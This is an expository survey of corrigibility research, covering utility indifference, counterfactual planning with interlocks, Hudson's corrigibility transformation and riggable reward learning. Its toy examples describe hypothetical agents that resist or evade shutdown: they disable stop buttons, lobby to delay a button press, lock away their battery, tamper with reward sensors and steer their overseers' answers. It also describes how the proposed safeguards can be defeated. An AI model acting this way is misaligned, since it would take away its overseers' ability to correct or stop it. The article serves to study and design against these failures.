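| Ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent writes the second kind. A shutdown that leaves the machines running would be disastrous under U_S, but the correction rises by 1,000 to offset the loss. The paper proves that the agent makes this choice no matter how small the convenience or how large the harm.

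The same applies to the button itself. If its battery is running down, replacing it lowers U_N and gains nothing if nobody presses the button, so the agent lets it run down. Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets the standard that the AI should want to preserve the switch and its effects even if it can modify itself. The 2015 construction does not meet this standard.

Soares and colleagues trace this failure to a conflict between their desiderata about successors and about maximising U_N. An agent that behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser will not spend resources on safeguards that do not increase U_N. The designers therefore have to decide how much U_N the agent should give up for such safeguards. If they set no limit, the agent might spend its resources checking again and again that it could still shut down.

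### Managing the news

The condition "no press" causes a different problem when the agent can choose the circumstances in which somebody presses the button. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that just watches the coin expects 5. But it could also build a small mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so

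E[U_N | no press; build the arm] = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10.

The agent builds the arm, even though the coin is as likely to land tails as before. It values this plan at 10 because, if the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the correction gives it the amount it expected if the button was not pressed.

A lottery gives a more extreme example of the error. Suppose an agent buys a ticket and builds a device that presses its shutdown button unless the ticket wins. The agent then values the ticket as a sure win, although the ticket will almost certainly lose and the agent will be shut down. Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, discussed such devices in 2014, calling them "infinite improbability drives".

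An agent that can't reach its own button could get the same effect by committing itself to do something destructive whenever events turn out worse than it expected, so that the programmers shut it down. Conversely, if the programmers tend to press the button after news that the agent rates as very good, the agent has reason to change that tendency. The agent therefore violates the desiderata against causing and preventing a press, even though it never gains by changing the overall chance of one.

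Soares and colleagues thought that counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem. The agent would estimate what would happen if nobody pressed the button, instead of conditioning on nobody pressing it. They considered the neglect of shutdown harder to fix, because it comes from the compensation itself.

The subtraction in f is also suspect. The wiki article *utility indifference* discusses a version whose correction is the best expected value under the old utility function minus the best under the new one. The article now describes this version as flawed, citing an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, and offers the rule of thumb that one should never put a negative sign in front of a utility function. An agent whose total includes a negated U_S may gain when U_S falls.

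### Three aims and a robot at a concert

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, separate three aims that earlier work had run together:

- Event-dependent rewards make the reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to change the event's probability.
- Effective disbelief makes the agent behave as if a particular event could never happen.
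- Seamless transition makes the agent switch from one reward function to another without trying to bring the switch about, prevent it or prepare for it.

They illustrate all three with a robot at a concert venue that sells alcohol. Half of the people who arrive are adults and half are minors. The robot sees whether each person looks adult, and appearance is accurate two times out of three. It can give the person an "18 and over" wristband, refuse one, or ask for identification, which reduces its reward by 1. If it doesn't ask, there is a 1 per cent chance that a human checks the person afterwards. The human corrects any mistake and deducts 1 from the robot's reward. Later, the same robot works at the bar, where it gains 1 for each drink served to somebody with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink served to somebody without one.

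The designers would like the robot to give wristbands to people who look adult. It would then make a mistake with one person in three, and a human would catch 1 per cent of these mistakes, so its expected fine is 1/300. Half of the people would end up with a wristband and get a drink. The robot's expected total per person is

1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300, or about 0.497.

If it gives everyone a wristband, it makes a mistake with every minor, and its expected fine rises to 1/200. But only the minors whom a human catches lose their wristbands, so it sells a drink to 199 people in 200:

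199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100.

The robot therefore gives everyone a wristband. The designers meant the wristband to tell the robot whom to serve, but the robot also decides who gets one.

Seamless transition fixes this with a corrective reward. Let R be the first reward function, here the one for work at the door, and R′ the second, here the one for work at the bar. At the moment of the switch, the robot receives

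C = V\*(R) − V(R′).

The robot maximises R′ + C, where C = V\*(R) − V(R′). V\*(R) is the expected total under R if the robot followed the best policy for R from then on, and V(R′) is the expected total under R′ given what the robot will actually do. Before the switch, the reward the robot expects from R′ cancels against the subtracted V(R′), which leaves V\*(R). After the switch, the robot has already received C and can't change it, so only R′ matters. Theorem 17 states that the robot's policy is optimal for R up to the switch and for R′ afterwards.

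| Policy at the door | Door reward | Bar reward | Total without correction | Total with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wristbands for those who look adult | −1/300 | 1/2 | 149/300 | −1/300 |
| Wristbands for everyone | −1/200 | 199/200 | 99/100 | −1/200 |
| Identification from everyone | −1 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |

The correction takes away the whole bar reward in each row. The robot then prefers the first policy, because that policy has the smallest expected fine, and the robot still serves the people with wristbands when it gets to the bar.

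The same formula gives the right corrective reward in the ten-step task, whatever the new reward function is. If the new function gives 2 per step, the agent expects 18 from the nine steps after the update, so C = 9 − 18 = −9, and allowing the update yields 1 + 18 − 9 = 10. If it gives 0.5 per step, C = 9 − 4.5 = 4.5, and the total is again 10. An agent with the corrective reward actually receives this total, which the TI-ignoring agent only imagined.

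### Stand-ins for the real event

Armstrong and O'Rourke require the events in an event-dependent reward to be unriggable, meaning that the agent's policy does not affect their probability. The wristband does not meet this requirement. One solution is to base the reward on what would have happened under a fixed default policy. But people may want to control the agent through the event that actually occurs, and for this Armstrong and O'Rourke propose the causal counterfactual.

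Suppose the agent should maximise R₁ if X happens and R₀ if it doesn't. The designers look for two unriggable events to stand in for these outcomes, Y₁ for X and Y₀ for its absence. Y₁ must never be more probable than X would be under the policy that makes X least likely, and the corresponding condition holds for Y₀. Each stand-in must be statistically independent of the reward it is paired with, and after every history at least one of them must still be possible. The agent then maximises

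I(Y₀) × R₀ + I(Y₁) × R₁,

where I(Y) is 1 if Y happened and 0 if it did not, or the probability that it happened if the history leaves this open. Once the agent can no longer avoid X, Y₀ has become impossible, and the agent maximises R₁. If X can no longer happen, it maximises R₀.

In the concert example, X is "this person has no wristband", Y₀ is "a human checked this person, who is an adult", and Y₁ is "a human checked this person, who is a minor". The robot can't affect a person's age or the human's random checks. It now gets a reward of 1 for serving a drink if Y₀ happened, −1 if Y₁ happened, and 0 otherwise.

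At the bar, the robot usually doesn't know whether a human checked the customer. But a checked minor would have no wristband, so a customer with one can only belong to Y₀ or to neither group. If the customer looks adult and got the wristband from the robot, the probability of Y₀ is 2/299 and the probability of Y₁ is zero, so the robot serves the drink. At the door, giving out extra wristbands no longer helps. The expected bar reward is 1/200 whether the robot gives wristbands to everyone or only to those who look adult, because only checked adults contribute to it, and they all end up with a wristband. After the fines, giving wristbands to everyone yields 0, and giving them only to those who look adult yields 1/600.

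The method requires a suitable pair of events to stand in for the human's decision to correct the agent or not. With a shutdown button, these might be rare faults that trigger the button or jam it. The agent would then plan for the faults, and its plans would go wrong wherever a fault differs from a human decision. For example, a person who finds the button jammed may try to shut the agent down some other way, but a person who never wanted to press it would not.

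Effective disbelief, which makes an agent act as if an unriggable event Z could never happen, is simpler to implement. The designers give the agent a constant reward if Z happens and its usual reward otherwise. Every plan then earns the same reward in the worlds where Z happens, so the agent ignores those worlds when choosing a plan. At the concert, Z is "no human checks this person", so the robot behaves as if a human will check everybody. Giving wristbands to those who look adult is then worth 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and giving them to everyone is worth 1/2 − 1/2 = 0.

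### How stable and accurate the correction has to be

Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the corrective reward is unstable, because an agent that deleted C would not gain or lose any expected reward. Nothing in its calculation therefore gives it a reason to keep the term that makes it safe. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of R′:

C = V\*(R) − (1 − ε) × V(R′),

for some small number ε. The agent then keeps a fraction ε of what it expects from R′, which they say would make C more stable while the agent probably still behaves as Theorem 17 describes.

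With this change, the honest policy at the concert, giving wristbands to those who look adult, is worth −1/300 + ε/2, and giving them to everyone is worth −1/200 + 199ε/200. The honest policy saves the robot only 1/600 in fines, so giving everyone a wristband is worth more as soon as ε exceeds 1/297. If the robot keeps even 1 per cent of its bar reward, it goes back to giving everyone a wristband.

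The designers must also compute the correction with the agent's own model of the world, even if they have a better one. A correction based on the true value makes the agent indifferent only if the agent's beliefs are also true. Suppose that in the ten-step task the designers correctly estimate that the new function will yield 18 and set C to −9, but the agent expects it to yield only 10. The agent then values the update at 1 + 10 − 9 = 2 and blocks it to get 9. If it expects 30, it values the update at 22 and has reason to cause it.

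None of the three methods gives the agent a reason to help. The robot at the door would not put glasses out for its later shift, because glasses are worth nothing under R. Armstrong and O'Rourke hope further research will go beyond indifference, to agents that actively help people guide them towards better rewards.

### A corrigible car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) replies directly to the 2015 paper and argues that part of its negative result comes from modeling the agent's utility function as something outside the world, where nothing can damage it. Such an agent has no reason to protect its utility function. Holtman makes the reward function part of the state of the world, as in the models of Everitt and colleagues. His agent is TI-considering, so it protects the whole function, including the part that takes effect after a button press.

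Holtman's example is an agent that runs a car factory. In each time step it can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 each. People gradually learn about the disadvantages of petrol cars and, at the end of step 6, press a button that changes the value of a petrol car to −2. The agent can also build one petrol car fewer and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. The simulated agent predicts its small world perfectly and finds the best plan. Without an indifference correction, it lobbied for a later press whenever it could delay the press at all. If each lobbying action could delay the press by 1.5 steps or more, people did not press the button during the factory's 25-step lifetime.

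Holtman adds a correction at the moment of the press:

f_c = V(R_N) − V(R_S),

where R_N and R_S are the reward functions for before and after the press, and V is the value of continuing with each from the present state. With this term, the agent did not lobby at any strength he tested. It built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars after that.

The formula resembles the 2015 one but doesn't condition on whether somebody presses the button. Holtman's agent can predict the press with certainty, in which case "no press" has zero probability and conditioning on it means dividing by zero, as Armstrong had warned. When Holtman simulated the 2015 correction, he had to insert an arbitrary value where this happened, and the agent lobbied.

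He also simulated a version of the coin and the arm, in which the agent could gamble between building twenty cars and building none, and an arm would press the button if the agent lost. With the 2015 correction, the agent gambled at every probability of winning he tried, from 0.3 to 0.7. With f_c, it gambled only when the odds were even or better. It still ignored what the arm would do, so if the gamble is good and the arm uses no resources, this agent will also set up its own shutdown.

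The term f_c alone doesn't make the agent prepare for the button press. In one simulation, the agent interrupted production in step 6 to improve its petrol line, just before the people pressed the button and made the improvement useless. In another, a process was going to disable electric car production at step 10, and the agent could prevent this at step 3 by giving up a single car. It didn't, so it soon had nothing useful to do after the press.

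Holtman therefore adds a second term, g_c, which imposes a penalty of 10,000 whenever an agent with the post-press function could not achieve some minimum value from the present state. With g_c, the agent gave up the car and built a second assembly line that would stop on command. With f_c alone, it was indifferent between this line and an unstoppable one. The 2015 construction could not produce such choices because it made the agent behave exactly like a U_N-maximiser before a press. Holtman departs somewhat from that behaviour by adding a concern for shutdown to the pre-press reward.

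### What the proof assumes

Holtman claims that the agent with both terms satisfies all five desiderata of the 2015 paper, and a sixth about maintaining the equipment needed for shutdown. His proof assumes that the agent always has an optimal action that leaves its reward function intact, that each reward function gives the same values no matter which one the agent is running, and that the rest of the world does not react to which one is installed.

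The last assumption excludes a plan that Holtman calls "virtual self-sabotage". The agent builds a detector that would slow down electric car production if it found R_S alone installed. In reality, the detector never goes off, because the agent always runs the combined function. But f_c subtracts the value that a pure R_S agent would achieve, and in that calculation the detector does go off. This lowers the subtracted value and raises the agent's compensation, so the agent starts lobbying for an earlier press. The rule about negative signs is meant to prevent this kind of problem. Holtman removes it by changing the calculation so that the detector can't distinguish between the functions. The improved version assumes only that the agent can preserve its reward function.

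That assumption can also fail. In one simulation, a visitor offered the agent free petrol cars if it removed f_c from its reward function. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then lobbied against the button. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the function, the agent accepted only when offered about 5,000 cars. But a large penalty might lead an agent to build elaborate defences against unlikely accidents. It also makes the agent easier to blackmail, since the agent would have reason to give in to even a weak threat to alter its function.

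Some of the desiderata depend on engineering. If disabling the button raised production by 1 per cent, the corrected agent would have a reason to disable it. Holtman recommends designing the button so that disabling it takes a lot of resources. For example, a control centre could regularly send signed permission messages, and people would "press the button" by no longer sending them. He also gives no general guarantee that subagents with narrower tasks can be stopped. R_S counts finished cars, so if the agent builds a line that makes only engines, R_S gives it no reason to make that line stoppable. Holtman expects that advanced agents would usually try to keep control of their subagents anyway, but he does not prove it.

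Holtman later found that satisfying all six desiderata is not enough. The 2020 revision of his paper describes an agent that provably meets them but still does some "lobbying for other reasons". Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, extends the method from a stop button to an input terminal through which people can keep revising the agent's goals. He claims only that this safety layer will "partially, and sometimes fully" suppress the incentive to resist. Indifference also gives the agent no reason to care whether a correction is good, or to warn the people at the terminal if they are about to install the wrong function because of a misunderstanding.

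## Agents that plan as if no correction will come

An indifference method changes the agent's reward and leaves its predictions alone. Designers can instead keep the reward function and change the future the agent plans for, so that nothing in that future depends on whether people correct the agent. The TI-ignoring agent plans in roughly this way, and effective disbelief gets a similar result for random events by adjusting the reward. Two later proposals turn the idea into complete designs. In one, the agent plans with a deliberately false model of the world. In the other, the agent has an option to refuse corrections and takes it into account when planning, but does not use it.

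### A learning world and a planning world

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) divides the agent's work between two worlds. The learning world is the one the agent actually acts in. At each step, the agent records the state, its action and the next state. A learning system uses this record to produce a function L(s′ | s, a) that approximates the true transition function T(s′ | s, a).

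At every step, the agent builds a new model called the planning world. This model starts from the current state, uses L to predict what follows, and adds up the rewards given by the reward function R. The agent finds the best policy in the planning world and performs that policy's first action in the learning world.

An agent whose planning world is as accurate as it can make it is an ordinary planning agent. Holtman's designs deliberately make the planning world inaccurate in one respect. The designers change only the model the agent uses to find its plan, so they don't have to keep the agent ignorant of anything. L can still contain everything there is to know about the stop button and its wiring.

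### Stopping an agent that doesn't plan for being stopped

An interlock is a mechanism that stops a machine under certain conditions. Holtman's safety-interlock agent has two modes, "go" and "stop". In "go" it performs the best action from the planning world, and in "stop" it does nothing. It switches to "stop" permanently as soon as one of these conditions holds:

- somebody has pressed the stop button;
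- the agent has run for more than T_max steps;
- the agent's expected total reward in the planning world exceeds U_max.

The time limit helps if the overseers can no longer press the button. The third condition guards against a sudden gain in power. If the agent's expected total jumps, it has found a way to achieve much more than before, perhaps through greater intelligence or new resources, and its overseers may not be able to keep up.

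The agent plans with a model of the world that contains none of these interlocks. In that model, people may press the button, and the predicted state will include the press, but the agent continues as before.

Suppose a robot has five days to repair a road. It can repair 10 metres a day, and its reward is the number of metres it repairs. It correctly predicts that its supervisors will press the stop button at the end of day 1. It could spend day 1 disabling the button instead of repairing the road.

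| What the robot does on day 1 | Total in the real world | Total in the planning world |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the road | 10 | 50 |
| Disables the button | 40 | 40 |

An agent that planned with the accurate model would disable the button. The interlock agent repairs the road, and it stops when the supervisors press the button that evening.

Holtman argues that only the agent in the planning world maximises R, and that this agent has no interlocks to remove. The real agent merely carries out the action that the planning produces. Holtman therefore rejects the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent will notice that the interlocks reduce its reward and try to remove them, because it confuses the two agents. This reply is correct for any agent that really has this structure, however intelligent it is.

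But the structure removes only the direct incentive to control the button. Holtman imagines an agent rewarded for making paperclips, which considers threatening to kill people unless they help. If its model predicts people's reactions correctly, it may find that the threat works better once nobody can reach the button. The best plan in the planning world could then begin by blocking access to it. With luck, the expected paperclip total under this plan exceeds U_max, and the third interlock stops the agent before it takes the first step. Otherwise, the overseers have to reach the button before the agent blocks it.

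### A terminal for new reward functions

Holtman's second main design has an input terminal through which people can replace the reward function. He begins with an unsafe version, which scores each step with whatever function the terminal supplies at that step. The current function counts new paperclips. The agent can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to enter a function that always returns 10^10000. The second action earns nothing in the first step but 10^10000 in the next. The agent would start a fight for the terminal even if it thought it had only a 1 per cent chance of winning.

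In the safer version, the planning world takes its reward function from the terminal once, at the first step, and uses it for all later rewards. The agent's later actions in that world don't depend on the terminal either, so typing in a new function loses the agent 10 paperclips and gains it nothing. The real agent still reads the terminal at every step, so if people install a new function, the next planning world starts with it.

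This is in effect a TI-ignoring agent. According to Holtman, it behaves exactly like the agent in his 2020 paper, which he built with an indifference method. Compensating an agent for a correction can therefore produce the same behaviour as leaving the correction out of its plans. The earlier agent needed a complicated balancing term and long proofs. For the new agent, a causal influence diagram of the planning world shows the main safety property directly, because no path leads from later terminal signals to a reward.

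The agent is indifferent to the terminal's signal, but the terminal is also a physical object, and an agent that makes paperclips could use it for scrap metal. Holtman addresses this by putting the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent an easier source of metal and spare parts nearby. This works only if the agent's learned model represents these facts accurately.

### Protecting the computer and stopping other agents

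The computer that runs the agent, which Holtman calls the compute core, is a physical object too. Suppose a sensor counts paperclips and sends the count to a register in it, where the reward function reads the count. The agent can raise the count by making paperclips, altering the sensor, or writing a larger number into the register. Writing to the register might also destroy the interlock software. Leaving the stop button out of the planning world doesn't help, because a false count raises the reward there as well.

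Holtman limits the reward per step to M. If M is 5,000 and the discount factor is 0.9, no plan can be worth more than B = 5,000/(1 − 0.9) = 50,000. He surrounds the paperclip sensor and the computer with burglar-alarm sensors and subtracts β × B from the reward for each step in which they detect an intrusion. Suppose a tampering plan has a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection. With β = 200, the expected penalty is at least 0.01 × 200 × 50,000 = 100,000, which is twice the most the agent could gain.

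A very large β, like Holtman's earlier penalty for changing the reward function, may lead the agent to build elaborate defences that could endanger bystanders. Holtman's alternative is a honeypot, a button that gives more reward than B and has its own alarm. The penalty for setting off this alarm is larger than the button's reward but smaller than the penalties for the other alarms. If an agent with limited resources discovers an easy way to fool the alarms, it will go to the honeypot first. Pressing the button activates an interlock, which the agent doesn't try to avoid because its planning world doesn't include the interlock.

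The agent may also build a second agent as a helper. Interlocks don't exist in the planning world, so giving the helper any would bring no benefit there, and it will probably have none. The limit U_max applies to the two agents' combined expected achievements, and it may stop the first agent before the helper is finished. But if the total passes the limit only after the helper has started, the first agent stops and the helper keeps running. Holtman considers the general problem of stopping such helpers unsolved.

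He also says that no technique can provably reduce the remaining risk to zero. The learned model may be wrong about an action that damages an interlock, or the agent may damage one by taking a random action to learn. He therefore recommends combining several independent safety mechanisms.

### Making refusal free

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) lets the agent refuse correction, so pressing the stop button only requests that it stop. Each time the agent acts, it chooses a base action, such as repairing the road, and decides whether to accept any update that arrives in the meantime or reject it without penalty.

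The method transforms a goal G, made up of a reward function and a discount factor, into a corrigible goal G_C. Hudson's definition of a corrigible goal covers only updates sent through designated channels, such as an official shutdown button. A goal is corrigible if the agent's optimal actions in every state would stay the same even if, from any chosen group of states, these updates were certain to leave the goal unchanged. An agent with such a goal never acts to avoid these updates, although it may still resist a stranger who tries to reprogram it.

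Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward, by the original goal, if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts optimally. Hudson builds the new goal in four steps:

1. The agent receives Q(s, a) as an immediate reward and gives later rewards no weight. It makes the same choices as before, because its immediate reward is a forecast of the whole future. It also still avoids updates, since the forecast includes what it would lose.
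2. The agent gains the option of rejecting updates for free. It then has no reason to pay for any other way of preventing them.
3. The agent receives the value of each base action with rejection, whether or not it actually rejects.
4. The agent receives a small bonus δ for accepting.

The resulting rewards are

R_C(s, a, reject) = Q(s, a, reject);

R_C(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, reject) + δ.

For the road robot, ignoring discounting, the values on day 1 are:

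| Base action | Response to the request | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the road | Rejects | 50 | 50 |
| Repairs the road | Accepts | 10 | 50 + δ |
| Disables the button | Rejects | 40 | 40 |
| Disables the button | Accepts | 40 | 40 + δ |

With the original goal, the robot would repair the road and reject the shutdown, but with the transformed goal it repairs the road and accepts. It receives the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not a shutdown request arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one. An error in the estimate of Q doesn't weaken the preference for accepting, because the same estimate appears in both formulas and accepting is always better by exactly δ.

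The robot has to be myopic, meaning that it maximizes only its immediate reward. If it gave full weight to later rewards, rejecting the request on day 1 and working through the week would bring it forecasts of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 on successive days, a total of 150. Accepting would bring it only 50 + δ, so it would reject. With a discount factor of zero, the later forecasts don't count, and the robot compares only 50 with 50 + δ.

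Myopia also lets the designers give the agent its reward after it chooses an action but before it carries the action out. Any change the agent then makes to its own beliefs or goal comes too late to raise that reward. Hudson proves that the agent therefore has no incentive to tamper with its goal, even if it has learned to value reward in a way that would otherwise favour tampering.

### What the theorem guarantees

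Hudson's main theorem has two parts. The first is that G_C is corrigible for every basic goal G, meaning one that doesn't itself assign value to preventing updates. The proof is that R_C depends on the future only through forecasts in which the agent rejects updates. Making updates ineffective doesn't change these forecasts, so it doesn't change the optimal actions.

The second part, on performance, assumes that the agent's goal doesn't affect how its environment responds to an action, which is close to the privacy assumption of Everitt and colleagues. Under this condition, some optimal policy for G_C takes the same base actions as an optimal policy for G, and the two earn the same expected reward, measured by G, up to the first update signal. The condition fails if people treat an agent differently because of its goal. Hudson expects such failures to favour the transformed goal, because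 people are probably more willing to cooperate with a corrigible agent. The theorem also holds when the agent sees only part of its environment, provided it can fully observe its own goal.

An extension covers helpers, the agents that an agent creates. Each agent can veto updates to its helpers and to all their descendants, so updating a helper requires the consent of every agent above it. The transformation then penalises creating any agent that would not pass corrigibility on, which requires a list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson acknowledges that this model is stylised and that researchers still need to define when one agent has created another.

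According to Hudson, the basic transformation satisfies four of the five desiderata of Soares and colleagues, and the extension addresses the fifth, about subagents. In the ICML 2026 version of *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson adds that the transformed goals perform best among all corrigible goals and give the agent a reason to let people override an action midway.

The example of the coin and the mechanical arm shows one advantage of this approach over the 2015 construction. The earlier agent valued the arm because "no press" implied that the coin had landed heads. Hudson's agent evaluates what would happen if it built the arm and rejected any shutdown request. It would still get 0 if the coin landed tails, so its expected value is 5 with or without the arm. Holtman's interlock agent reaches the same result because the press has no effect in its planning world.

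This result requires the agent to judge an action by what it causes, not by what it is evidence for. Hudson models agents this way, using causal decision theory, in *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, a forum post about the proposal. A commenter objected that language models can choose to follow other decision theories. Hudson replied that training would probably select against this and that developers could also train for causal reasoning explicitly, but he doubted that such training would be robust.

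### When the correction does come

The road robot might also have a third option, which is to strip the old surface from the whole road on day 1 and then lay 15 metres a day for the remaining four days. This plan repairs 60 metres if nobody stops the robot, so both designs choose it. The supervisors press the button on the evening of day 1 and the robot obeys, leaving the whole road stripped and none of it repaired.

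The plan would still be poor if the supervisors were only 90 per cent likely to press the button. Repairing the old surface would yield 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 14 metres on average, and stripping it would yield 0.1 × 60 = 6. Hudson's performance result doesn't exclude this waste, because it compares an agent that has the transformed goal with one that has the original goal, which can reject the request and would also strip the road.

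Holtman suggests that a more advanced agent could follow a prepared shutdown routine, such as laying a temporary surface, instead of doing nothing. Hudson answers that designers can include safe shutdown in the original goal. If the reward function deducted 20 for leaving the road bare overnight, stripping would be worth at most 40, and the robot would choose ordinary repairs. Either remedy works for hazards that the designers foresee. Hudson concedes that a corrigible agent may do permanent damage before anyone updates it, and points to research on agents that act conservatively. Designers can't easily avoid the waste by letting the robot plan for the button press, because the prediction that makes stripping look worse also makes disabling the button look better.

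Both designs also require predictions about people whose attempts at correction fail. In simulations from Holtman's 2020 work, the people in the planning world attack the agent because their terminal doesn't work. This has complicated effects on what the real agent does, even though the real terminal works. Giving the people in the planning world stronger weapons can deter other agents from starting a fight, but Holtman warns that it may make the agent with the terminal more dangerous.

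Hudson's agent can go wrong in a similar way. If the supervisors would respond to a rejected request by removing the robot's battery, repairing the road and rejecting the request is worth only 10. Spending day 1 locking the battery compartment, if the robot can do so, is worth 40, so it does that and then accepts the shutdown request. Its goal still counts as corrigible, because removing the battery is not a designated channel. In the forum post, Hudson acknowledges that agents keep their incentive to resist other kinds of intervention, and suggests that this matters less if the agent expects people to try the designated channels first. But the transformed reward depends on what people would do after those channels had failed.

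The agent may also have little data about such cases. A real interlock agent does nothing after a press, so its record contains no examples of what happens when it continues to act. Hudson's agent needs estimates of the value of rejecting updates. It can learn some of this from steps when no request arrives, because accepting and rejecting then have the same consequences. To learn how people react to a refusal, it would have to refuse them sometimes or practise in a simulation. The same commenter thought the method would be feasible only in a simulation. Hudson replied that a pretrained model could shorten the process, and that the dangers of training outside a simulation apply to any attempt to train a powerful agent.

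Myopia ordinarily reduces performance. A robot that valued only today's metres would never spend a day on preparations, however much they would save later. Holtman describes a milder version, an agent that plans only N steps ahead, and considers it an advantage that this agent won't start long-term plans. Hudson avoids the loss of performance by including the long-term forecast in the immediate reward. The robot's performance then depends on the forecast's accuracy. If the robot wrongly predicts that stripping the road will yield 45 metres, it will miss a plan that would have yielded 60.

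Neither design gives the agent a reason to protect the correction channel, so the road robot, like the TI-ignoring agent, may cut the stop button's cable as a side effect of its plan. Hudson's definition allows this if the plan would be optimal even if the button had no effect. Hudson also warns that nothing discourages the agent from blocking updates when doing so loses it no reward, so designers must ensure that disrupting the channel lowers its reward. The forum post recommends a network of signals, including several buttons and a dead man's switch that shuts the agent down if any channel breaks, so that cutting the cable would stop the robot.

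## Learning a reward function while acting on it

Indifferent agents, TI-ignoring agents and Hudson's corrigible agents all know their reward function at every moment, and a correction replaces it from outside. Other agents start out unsure which reward function is right and learn about it from people as they work. Armstrong's *Learning values versus indifference* contrasts these agents with indifferent ones. An indifferent agent gains nothing by manipulating or listening to the people who might change its reward function. An uncertain agent can get more reward once it knows which reward function is right, so it has reason to learn and to protect the channel through which it learns. But some reward functions are easier to satisfy than others, so it also has reason to steer people's answers toward those.

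### Cake or death

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives a numerical example of both motives. An agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It thinks two value functions are equally likely, one that assigns 1 to each cake and nothing to deaths, and one that assigns 1 to each death and nothing to cakes. It can ask its programmers which is correct.

If the agent doesn't ask, its best option is to cause three deaths, which has an expected reward of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will do whatever the programmers say is right. Scoring each outcome with the reward function it will have learned by then gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent gains 0.5 by asking.

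A careless designer might instead have the agent score every outcome with its current values, which are split evenly, even after the programmers have answered. A cake is then worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. If the agent asks, each outcome is equally likely, for an average of 1. Causing three deaths without asking scores 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. A TI-considering agent blocks an update for the same reason.

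Scoring with the learned function removes this mistake but leaves another problem. Suppose the agent can predict that the programmers will say "cake". Asking is then worth 1, but not asking is still worth 1.5 because the agent stays evenly divided until it hears the answer, so it avoids the question. If it could instead make three cakes or one death, asking would be worth 3, and the agent would give up anything less than 1.5 to hear the answer it already expects.

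If an agent that reasons correctly about ordinary facts knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince it of something, it should be convinced today. The probability it assigns to a claim now must equal the average of the probabilities it might assign later, weighted by how likely each one is. Armstrong proposes the same requirement for values, "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action may change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct.

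Armstrong also shows that this requirement is too weak. Suppose the agent can make either three cakes or one death, or else one cake or three deaths, and will find out which before it acts. It predicts that the programmers, if asked, will say that the harder option is right. Asking has an expected value of 1 and not asking has an expected value of 1.5, so the agent again avoids asking. Yet asking doesn't change the expected probability that cakes are right, because cakes and deaths are equally likely to be the harder option. It changes that probability only given which option is harder. Armstrong therefore strengthens the requirement so that it must hold given any fact.

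### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, develop these ideas into a general theory. Their agent takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each one, which produces a complete history h. A reward-learning process ρ is a rule that gives

P(R | h, ρ),

the probability of each reward function R after the history h. The agent scores a history with the functions it has learned by the end, so the value of a policy π is

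V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) × Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R(h).

The policy affects this total by changing both what happens and which reward functions the agent uses to score it.

To isolate the second effect, let e(h) be the average of the reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities:

e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R.

The process is unriggable if, from every partial history h_m, the expected reward function

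Σ_h P(h | h_m, π) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is riggable. In a simple riggable case from *rigged reward learning*, a domestic robot has a switch by which people choose whether it should tidy or cook. Cooking earns more reward, so the robot sets the switch to "cook" itself or manipulates the person who sets it.

The stronger property concerns where the reward function comes from. Let an environment μ be a full description of how the world responds to the agent. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, but it has a prior probability for each. The process is uninfluenceable if there is a rule η, which assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that

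P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h).

In an uninfluenceable learning process, the history matters only as evidence about the environment. The agent can choose what evidence to look for, but its actions don't change which environment it is in. The expected probability of each environment is therefore the same under every policy, so every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

Everitt and colleagues represent the same idea with a hidden reward node in their diagrams. Armstrong (2020) matches the two models part by part in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*. He points out that the designers may intend the agent's data to reveal the user's true reward function, but the agent has only a fixed rule for getting from data to reward functions, so this intention doesn't affect it.

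### A child asks a parent about a career

In the 2020 paper's main example, a child is choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks either the mother or the father and treats the answer as final. If the answer is "banker", the child adopts the reward function R_bank, which gives a reward of 10. If it is "doctor", the child adopts R_doc, which gives 1 because succeeding as a doctor is harder. The learning rule stays the same, but its properties depend on what the child believes about the parents.

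| The child's beliefs | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Expected reward, asking the mother | Expected reward, asking the father |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Each parent's answer is an independent even chance | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

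If the parents agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because the right career is already a fact about the world that the child can discover by asking either parent.

If a child chooses a career by asking one parent, and the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the learning process is riggable. The child determines the answer by choosing which parent to ask, and so learns nothing from it.

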